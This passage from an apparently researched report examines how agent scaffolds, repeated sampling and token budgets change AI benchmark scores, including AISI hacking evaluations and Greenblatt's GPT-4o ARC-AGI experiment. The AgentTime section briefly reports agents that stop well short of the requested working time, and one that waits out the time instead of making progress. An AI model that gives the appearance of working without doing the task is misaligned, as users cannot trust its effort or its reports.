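| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% in a generalist scaffold | 68% in SWE-agent | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% in a generalist scaffold | 46% in SWE-agent | Zhang and colleagues |

These comparisons are less reliable than controlled experiments because different teams submitted many of the results under different conditions. The size of a gap also depends heavily on the weaker scaffold. The last two rows come from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which is built from 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. HAL's generalist scaffold, written to work on several benchmarks, often lost to scaffolds designed for a particular one. SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing software, beat it in 11 of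 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of research papers, the specialist scaffold won 9 of 12.

Sometimes the weaker scaffold has a plain defect. Liu and Han cite a case in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In their own tests, Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds. The likely cause is how OpenCode handles the limit on reply length. Claude Code prompts the model to continue after it hits the limit, but OpenCode does not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit failed. OpenCode is not always the weaker scaffold, though. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks and by less than 2 on the larger set.

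A shortage of space in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, can also produce a large gap. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one scaffold. The basic version kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The improved version shortened old tool results as space ran out, and told the model to change course when it kept repeating itself. Lewis ran an open Qwen model in both on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three window sizes:

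| Context window (tokens) | Tasks solved, basic version | Tasks solved, improved version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, the improved version raised the average share of each task's target tests that the model repaired from 28% to 49%. Part of this gain came from doing more work on each task, because the improved version kept going after the basic version had stopped and processed about twice as much text. With the largest window, the average share fell by 0.3 points, well within chance. Current models usually have windows much larger than 20,480 tokens, so the gain is most relevant to small local models and very long tasks. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also came from setups that handled memory differently.

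The scaffold's effect also depends on the kind of task, though the evidence for this is limited. In the experiment by Vats and Golev, OpenHands solved 69% of attempts at writing a new program from scratch, while the other two scaffolds solved 38%. On most other kinds of task the differences were small. Only eight of the 50 tasks involved writing a new program, so the advantage may not appear in a larger test.

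Some scaffolds suit one family of models better than another. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Training can create such differences. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records of work in one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another.

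Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed HAL's data in *Just a Wrapper?* and found that Claude models performed exceptionally well on CORE-Bench Hard when they ran in Claude Code. They suggest that Anthropic may benefit from training Claude inside Claude Code and adjusting the scaffold to suit Claude, but their data cannot confirm this. If they are right, the benefit does not extend to all work, since neither METR nor Liu and Han found a clear advantage from running Claude models in Claude Code on software tasks.

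Some evidence suggests that weaker models depend more on the scaffold, although Starace's results, as noted earlier, count against this as a general rule. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which tested five models in four scaffolds, cites an earlier benchmark in which weaker models were more dependent. Epoch AI also considers weaker models more sensitive, and reports that switching scaffolds alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

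### Scaffolds can change the cost much more than the score

In Vats and Golev's experiment, Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, a 40-fold difference for almost the same success rate. OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so most of the difference came from the amount of text per turn. A long history uses many tokens because the scaffold resends it to the model at every step. The difference in cost is probably smaller than 40-fold, since providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. Some of the token difference may also come from how the scaffolds count tokens.

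Gundlach and colleagues compared accuracy with cost in dollars across HAL. In the strongest cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch is worth about two years of progress. But the baseline in nearly all their comparisons is the same generalist scaffold, which makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. The specialists' advantage would have looked smaller against a better baseline and larger against one with no tools.

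The cost of a scaffold also depends on the model. Liu and Han found that the cheapest and most expensive scaffolds differed in cost by less than 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the study's hardest tasks. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. Spending more on a scaffold can therefore bring no benefit, and a buyer has to test the particular model and scaffold together to find out.

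### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in HAL's scores than models did. They predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about leading models on long tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the standard SEAL scaffold, while changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points.

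In other data, though, the scaffold mattered less than the model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.3%. The task explained 32%. Liu and Han also cite a benchmark on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and 16.8 points across 12 models in the same scaffold.

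These findings are compatible because the measured effect of a scaffold depends on which models and scaffolds are in the sample. Differences between models can explain very little of the variation in scores if the models are nearly equal, and scaffolds will seem to explain a lot if one of them works badly on the benchmark. A finding that scaffolds matter more than models may therefore not hold for a different sample.

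### Do rankings survive a change of scaffold?

A leaderboard would still rank models correctly if they all gained the same amount from a better scaffold. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested whether a small selection of tasks could replace a full benchmark, and found that rankings were stable across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. In one test, he selected tasks using the results from all but one scaffold, then predicted how the agents in the remaining scaffold would perform. The best method put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but its predictions of actual scores were much worse than they had been without the change of scaffold.

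Gundlach and colleagues compared models' ranks across scaffolds and found that switching scaffolds can change their order. On GAIA, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. On CORE-Bench Hard, the models that did best in the specialist scaffold tended to do worse in Claude Code. The order stayed largely the same on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and most of the other pairs of scaffolds preserved it moderately well.

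Ndzomga ranked agents, so GPT-5 in Codex and GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent were separate entries, and each kept the same scaffold. His result means that a well-chosen part of a benchmark can stand in for the whole, but not that the better of two models will stay ahead when both change scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues examined that second question.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured both kinds of stability on the same data. They used a reliability score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841. For models, the calculation is:

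reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

Here M is the variation due to lasting differences between models, T is the variation from models being better at some tasks than others, S is the variation from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and R is the remaining variation. The test has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/t but not S/s, so even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10 on these benchmarks. Reducing the rest of the uncertainty requires more scaffolds.

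Agreement between scaffolds on how the models rank also varied widely, from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The high agreement on CORE-Bench Hard seems to conflict with the reversal that Gundlach and colleagues found on that benchmark. A likely explanation is that their Claude Code results cover only Claude models, and small changes can easily reorder a few similar models.

For a leaderboard meant to show the most each model can do, Gundlach and colleagues recommend trying several scaffolds and taking the best result.

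### Tuning a scaffold on the test inflates the gain

Taking the best result can exaggerate the gain from a scaffold, because that result is partly due to luck. If ten runs of an unchanged scaffold can differ by 6 points, someone who tries ten useless variations and reports the best one may seem to have gained several points. Tuning also risks the overfitting described earlier.

Kapoor and colleagues found an extreme example on TAU-bench, a test of customer service. The scaffold in the benchmark's official repository gave models worked examples that included tasks from the test. The team discovered this only after it had paid for the runs and searched the logs automatically. It then excluded the scaffold's results.

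Held-out tasks guard against both luck and overfitting, as long as the developer does not adjust the scaffold after seeing the results on them. Similar tasks, such as bugs from the same software, should stay on the same side of the split, or the held-out tasks will be too much like those used for tuning.

Ndzomga used a version of this method called cross-validation, which holds out each agent or scaffold in turn and selects the tasks again using only data from the others. This makes better use of a small dataset than a single split, but it takes more computation.

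Few of the scaffold comparisons meet this standard. Lewis fixed the settings before the reported runs, but had developed them partly on tasks from the same benchmarks. The improved scaffold also helped three other models without further tuning. This is good evidence that it was not fitted to one model, but it may still have been fitted to the tasks. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialist scaffolds on HAL may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

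The same caution applies to reports of rapid improvement on Terminal-Bench 2. Zhang and colleagues list one project that raised a fixed model's score from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing prompts, checks and other parts of the scaffold. Another used automated tuning to raise GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%. How much of either gain would carry over to new work depends on which tasks guided the changes. METR tested commercial products largely as they came, without tuning them to the tasks, as did Liu and Han. The differences they found were mostly much smaller.

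## How much do more attempts and more tokens buy?

A scaffold also controls how much computation an agent may use on each task. Someone with a finished model can raise that amount by making many independent attempts, using more computation to choose among the answers, or letting one attempt run longer. Each method can raise a score by tens of points on one test and have almost no effect on another.

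### Many independent attempts

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of solving a task each time it tries. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task in 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, if the attempts are independent.

The formula applies to a single task, and putting a benchmark's average success rate into it can give badly wrong results. If a model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the other 99, its average success rate and its pass@100 are both 1%. Most benchmarks lie between this case and one where every task is equally hard. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had the small model Gemma-2B write 10,000 programs for each of a set of competition problems. Its success rate with one attempt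 was 0.02%. If that rate had applied to every problem, the model would have solved about 86% of them within 10,000 attempts, but it solved 7.1%.

A stronger model gained far more from far fewer attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per task with DeepSeek's model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while one attempt with GPT-4o in the same scaffold cost $39 and solved 24%. Repeated attempts did not help eight models from the Pythia family, which solved none of the competition problems even with 10,000 attempts each.

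Researchers don't know the true value of p, so they usually generate N attempts at a task, count the C correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

For two correct answers in ten attempts, this formula gives a pass@5 of 78%. The simpler formula, with the observed rate of 20% as p, gives 67%. Its estimates are too low on average, because p is uncertain and pass@5 rises more slowly as p increases.

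### Choosing the right answer

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which answer is correct. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a set of mathematics problems, and it produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of them in 100 attempts per problem and for 98.4% in 10,000. They then tried to pick a single answer to each problem by majority vote and with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems these methods got right by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

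Majority voting stops helping because it picks the model's most common answer, which a few dozen attempts are often enough to identify. If the correct answer appears 5% of the time and one wrong answer appears 30% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick a wrong answer.

Best-of-n selection with a learned judge can do better in principle, since a judge could recognise a correct answer that appears only once. But a larger pool also contains more wrong answers that the judge might overrate. If a judge accepts a wrong answer with probability f, the chance that it accepts at least one of k wrong answers is 1 − (1 − f)^k, the same formula as before. With f = 5% and ten wrong answers, this chance is about 40%.

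Exact checks avoid most of this problem. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a hacking exercise can hide a secret code that the agent has to find. With such a check, someone can keep trying until an answer passes, so pass@k realistically estimates what they could achieve. Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. In the competition set, the tests rejected known correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems.

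### Longer attempts at hacking tasks

A model can also keep working on the same attempt, which lets it build on what it has found and correct its mistakes. Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported results from hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The agents used compaction to continue when the context window filled up. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens increased the share of tasks solved at least once by about 8 percentage points, though the average success rate may have risen by a different amount.

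AISI also tested models on two simulated networks, using a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau.

The 59% gain is almost certainly relative. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 of the 32 steps on average. A gain of 59 percentage points would have raised that average to nearly 29 steps, but the best single run completed only 22. If the 59% refers to Opus 4.6 on this network, its average rose to between 15 and 16 steps, a gain of about 18 percentage points. On the industrial network, the newest models in the study averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

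Newer models soon did much better. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. AISI expected further gains from using more than 100 million tokens.

### Equal gains cost ever larger multiples

In AISI's hacking exercises, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points, a pattern called log-linear. AISI illustrates this with a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is between four and five doublings, each worth about 5 points. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would need another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

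Longer attempts also cost more. Attempts with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At the same price per token, an attempt that used 25 times as many tokens as a $60 one would cost $1,500, and a tester needs several attempts at each task.

Log-linear returns are common because tasks vary widely in how many tokens they require. Some need 100,000 tokens, others 1 million or 10 million. If roughly equal numbers of tasks fall into each of these ranges, each tenfold increase in the token budget lets the model solve about as many additional tasks as the last. Repeated attempts can produce the same pattern, since a task with a 1% success rate takes 100 attempts on average and one with a 0.1% rate takes 1,000. Ryan Greenblatt also found log-linear returns in his experiment with GPT-4o on ARC-AGI puzzles. The pattern must end when the benchmark has no more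 tasks that the model can solve.

Spending more on each attempt can also lower the cost per success, up to a point. Irregular, a company that ran its own hacking tests alongside AISI's, recommends calculating this figure by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost every attempt fails, and it rises again when the budget is very large, because much of the money goes on continuing attempts that went wrong long ago.

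### Gains outside cybersecurity

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* brought together results from cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic questions and medicine. It reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions, the gain was about 22% with up to 5 million tokens.

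AISI does not say whether these figures are relative or in points, but the 22% for HLE is probably relative. Its technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, reports that going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points on HLE on average, so the last part of that increase, from 1 million to 5 million, can't have added 22 points for the same models. The models solved about 42% of the questions with the full budget, so a relative gain of 22% would be 7 or 8 points. If the software figure is relative too, it corresponds to about 13 points on TerminalBench.

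The technical paper tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On each benchmark, it compared the largest budget that testers commonly use with a bigger one. The last column below shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, assuming log-linear returns between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
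|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because the budget rose by little more than a third. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

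On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. A model answering a medical question without tools can't check its answer in these ways. But the simple scaffold or the automatic grader could also have caused the plateau, so it doesn't prove that extra tokens are useless in medicine.

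The rules for these tests were also more lenient than an ordinary exam's. Models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and AISI usually counted the attempt as a success if any answer was correct. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was right. On HLE, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Most users can't tell a model whether its answer to an expert-level question is correct, so the 9-point gain is closer to what they would get.

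### Newer models gain more from long attempts

A fixed token budget can hide progress between generations of models. AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon for hacking, at 80% reliability, from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours.

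In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, newer models clearly gained more than older ones from each increase in tokens on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but this pattern was weak or absent on HLE, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. Most of the improvement between generations came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less came from using fewer tokens.

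A fixed token limit reduces performance most on long tasks. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed. The token count grew as human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1. At that rate, a task that takes a person 60 times longer needs between 18 and 60 times as many tokens.

AISI also gives rough examples: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the exponent implies, so they are better read as loose orders of magnitude. The number of tokens also varied a lot between tasks of the same length.

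Mathematics shows a similar relationship. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the tokens used per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers, on problems that the models solved fairly reliably. Most of the exponents relating tokens to human time were below 1, so token use usually grew more slowly than human time. But the chance of success fell exponentially as problems became longer, and on the hardest problems the main obstacle was getting a correct answer at all.

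### One long attempt or several short ones?

The same AISI paper compared spending a fixed total budget on one attempt with splitting it evenly across ten, counting a success if any of the ten was correct. Splitting the budget raised the average score on HLE from 42% to 61%. It added only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and about 6 on TerminalBench. An agent repairing software needs many steps to make progress, so ten short attempts may all end too soon.

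HealthBench showed the largest increase, from 50% to 78%, but this is hard to interpret because AISI converted the benchmark's continuous scores into passes and failures for this comparison and used a noisy automatic grader. When only the best of ten answers counts, one mistakenly high grade is enough for a pass, so errors in both directions don't cancel out, contrary to AISI's argument.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

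Even a strong agent eventually does better by starting again than by continuing. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program faster, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Raw scores on such problems aren't comparable, so they converted them to Elo ratings, which in chess express the chance that one player beats another.

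Elo also provides an exact benchmark for repeated attempts. Suppose two equally skilled people make n and m independent attempts at a problem, and each keeps their best. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first person wins with probability n/(n + m). These n-to-m odds correspond to a lead of 400 × log10(n/m) Elo points. Making ten times as many attempts therefore gives a 400-point lead on any problem where ties are negligible.

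Several agents initially gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing a session was better than starting a new one. In the combined results, all four agents had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues used the point where the rate fell below 400 to divide 100 million tokens among three sessions. The three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points higher than ten short ones. The best number of sessions will differ for other agents and problems.

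### An Olympiad case that combines all three

The International Mathematical Olympiad of 2025 produced one of the most striking gains. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, found that every model scored below 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models released before the contest, with 31.6%. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the same model to solve five of the six problems. Their procedure works like this:

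1. The model writes a solution, following a prompt that demands a rigorous proof.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now with a prompt for strict grading, lists errors and gaps in the argument.
4. It can review this list and remove complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The procedure accepts a solution that passes the check five times and gives up if serious errors keep appearing.

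Part of the gain probably came from letting Gemini think for longer. It could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens in one reply, and it nearly always reached that limit on the first step. Each later step allowed it up to 32,768 more. The repeated checks then helped select a sound proof.

Huang and Yang's result is not directly comparable with MathArena's. Huang and Yang say MathArena generated 32 solutions to each problem and had the model choose one for human graders, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* describes the setting as best-of-4. Huang and Yang ran their whole procedure several times to get a correct solution, and they do not state how many runs each problem took. MathArena's percentage also includes partial marks, whereas "five of six" counts complete solutions.

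A later test is more convincing because MathArena ran it independently. On a 2025 contest for university students, held after the code became public, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the procedure. The test still doesn't show how much of that gain of about 37 points came from the prompts and how much from the extra tokens. Huang and Yang also solved five Olympiad problems with both Grok-4 and GPT-5, so the method does not depend on one model.

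### Budgets that agents leave unused

A larger budget doesn't help if the agent stops early. When AISI's models received no feedback, 92% to 100% of attempts on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. On the fifth, TerminalBench, about a third of attempts used the full budget. A similar cause may explain why METR found that a budget of 32 million tokens barely helped Claude Code.

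In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents would work for longer when told to. They gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to spend a stated time on each. The longest time requested was typically 16 times the shortest. Claude Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times as long on the longest requests as on the shortest, GPT-5.6 Sol 5 times as long and GPT-6 Astra 12 times as long. Fable stopped early on 89% of its longest requests, typically after less than a third of the requested time.

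More time raised scores on only 23% to 25% of tasks. Scores stayed the same on nearly two thirds, which implies they fell on about one in eight. Each agent attempted a task only once at each length, so some of these changes are due to chance. Astra kept closest to the requested time but did not always use it to make progress. Of its 158 attempts that could be classified, it rechecked earlier work in 74 and waited for the time to pass in 14.

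Longer work does improve results on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for 15 minutes of work and 100% when they asked for an hour. It also adjusted its working time much more on open-ended projects, which can always be improved further. Liu and colleagues enforced longer work by resuming the same session whenever an agent stopped before 100 million tokens. All four agents ended with better solutions than they had at smaller budgets, although the improvement slowed.

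## What did sampling thousands of programs from GPT-4o on ARC-AGI show?

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each of 100 visual puzzles, and kept the programs that reproduced the puzzle's examples. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o solved 9% of such puzzles. Greenblatt reached 50% after six days of work. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), he reported how much most of the steps added.

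### The puzzles and what they measure

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, which has interactive games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to reconstruct the covered part of a nearly symmetrical pattern.

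Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle therefore has a different rule, which uses only ideas that children learn by about age four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on one set of 100 puzzles, while GPT-3 scored 0% on a different set.

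ARC-AGI-1 has four sets of puzzles:

- 400 public training puzzles, which are easy and teach the format.
- 400 public evaluation puzzles, which are harder and let researchers test their own systems.
- 100 semi-private puzzles, for systems that use commercial models. ARC Prize has never published them, but the companies receive them whenever someone tests their models.
- 100 private puzzles, for systems that run without internet access.

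Greenblatt's 50% comes from the public evaluation set.

### How the method worked

1. The system showed GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and as text. The text gave the colour of each cell by its coordinates, as in a spreadsheet. For many puzzles it also listed the connected shapes and the cells that changed between the two grids.
2. The prompt contained several handwritten examples of careful reasoning about other puzzles. It told GPT-4o to work out the rule and then write a Python program that applies it. With images, the prompt was usually about 30,000 tokens long.
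3. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle, and the system ran each one on the puzzle's example grids.
4. The system took the 12 programs that came closest and showed GPT-4o how their output differed from the correct grids. GPT-4o then wrote about 3,000 repaired versions, with more attempts going to the closest programs.
5. The programs that got every example right voted on the answer for the new grid, and the system submitted the three most common answers.

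The examples are an imperfect verifier because a program can fit three examples and still have the wrong rule. The last step therefore needs a vote.

| Setup | Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts pooled | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts pooled, plus repair | about 8,160 | 50% |

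Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points, the same log-linear pattern that AISI found in its hacking exercises. At that rate, a better prompt that adds 5 points saves a lot of sampling. Greenblatt estimates that reaching 37% would have taken about 43,000 programs with the first prompt and about 4,100 with the best one. Pooling the four prompts added no benefit, because the weaker prompts cancelled out any gain from variety.

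The largest gain came from having GPT-4o repair nearly correct programs, given a list of their mistakes. Repair solved about 20% of the puzzles that the system was still getting wrong, which raised its accuracy from 37% to 50%. Reaching 50% without repair would have taken about 100,000 programs from the best prompt, so about 3,000 repair attempts replaced about 95,000 attempts from scratch.

Part of the gain came from working around weaknesses that had little to do with reasoning. GPT-4o could not read the colours in images of grids larger than 12 by 12, so the text versions were essential. It also often made small coding errors, such as being off by one row, which repeated attempts and repair can fix.

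### How reliable was the 50%?

Greenblatt used only 100 puzzles to save money, which gives a standard error of 5 points, so the system's true score on the full set could plausibly have been anywhere from 40% to 60%. He allowed three guesses per puzzle, but the system still solved 48% with the two guesses the leaderboard allows. He had tuned the prompts on other puzzles, so the 100 were held out. The project cost around $40,000, apparently mostly in GPT-4o fees. The system also used over 1,000 times as much computation per puzzle as earlier entries, which might have scored higher if they had used as much.

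Readers soon disputed the "SoTA" (state of the art) claim in the title. The best earlier system had scored 34% on the private puzzles but about 52% on the public evaluation set. Greenblatt accepted the correction and wrote that he would not have claimed a record if he had known.

Other readers pointed out that the public puzzles were on GitHub, so GPT-4o had probably seen them in training. Chollet and colleagues report that in a later test by ARC Prize, the system scored 43% on the semi-private set and 42% on all 400 public evaluation puzzles. This largely answers the objection, because the public score should have been clearly higher if GPT-4o had memorised solutions.

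The frequently quoted 43% therefore refers to the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 5% on the same set with a plain prompt, so the system added 38 points. The system sampled 2,048 programs per puzzle, about a quarter of the original number. At 3 points per doubling, that reduction would lower the two-guess score from 48% to 42%, so using fewer programs could explain the whole drop to 43%.

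### Did the model learn, or did the search adapt?

Greenblatt wrote partly in reply to Chollet, who had argued that language models do not learn anything while in use. Greenblatt sets out three statements that cannot all be true:

1. Solving half of these puzzles requires at least a little learning about each one.
2. Choosing among several thousand programs does not count as learning.
3. Language models never learn while in use.

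He rejects the third. Selection can find a correct program only if the model writes one, and several thousand random Python programs would almost certainly include none. Simple arithmetic supports him. Choosing one program out of 8,000 supplies about 13 bits of information (2¹³ is 8,192), enough to specify roughly two characters of code. The rest of the program has to come from the model and its prompt. Repair feeds back more information than selection supplies, but the system solved 37% of the puzzles without repair.

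Chollet credits the search with most of the adaptation to unfamiliar puzzles. In Knoop and Chollet (2024), *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, he describes a language model as a database of memorised programs. A prompt retrieves the programs that match it, and the model fails when nothing matches closely. For example, he reports that models of the time could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, only for commonly used shifts. In his view, GPT-4o supplies rough guesses about which programs are plausible, and the search turns them into a solution to an unfamiliar puzzle. Chollet had recommended this combination for ARC-AGI since 2019, so Greenblatt's success fitted his theory too.

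Search without a language model also did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues found that entries in the 2020 competition, all using brute-force search, had together solved 49% of the private puzzles. A score near 50% is therefore weak evidence of learning. But those entries combined operations that people had designed for grid puzzles, while GPT-4o wrote in a general programming language, which allows far more possible programs. Such search has also done less well on ARC-AGI-2. The method in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) solved 13% of the public evaluation puzzles without a neural network, though it cost only a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle.

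The experiment shows that GPT-4o used the examples to concentrate its attempts near the right program. Whether that counts as learning or retrieval depends partly on definitions. The two sides disagreed more clearly about the future. Greenblatt expected larger models to solve ARC-AGI and many other tests with suitable tools and prompts, while Knoop and Chollet thought that scaling up the same kind of model would not be enough.

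### Whose capability was it?

On Redwood Research's blog, one reader found it odd to credit GPT-4o with intelligence when Greenblatt had reshaped the problem to make it easier. Greenblatt replied, "Certainly some credit goes to me and some to GPT4o." He wrote that the system would have been much worse without his tuning and would not have worked at all without a model about as good as GPT-4o. He compared his work on the prompts to teaching, and his work on the grids to giving a blind person tools for seeing. Another critic objected that a person had studied the benchmark and devised the algorithm, and would have to do so again for a different kind of task.

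A safety evaluator has to allow for determined users, so they should use the 43% score, along with the six days and $40,000 it took to develop the system. Someone who plans to give GPT-4o unfamiliar puzzles without building anything around it should expect a score closer to 5%.

ARC-AGI is unusually well suited to sampling many programs, because every puzzle comes with examples on which each program can be tested automatically. Many real tasks can't be checked this way. Greenblatt warned that this kind of effort could raise ARC-AGI scores massively without helping on more realistic work.

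### Stronger models needed less search

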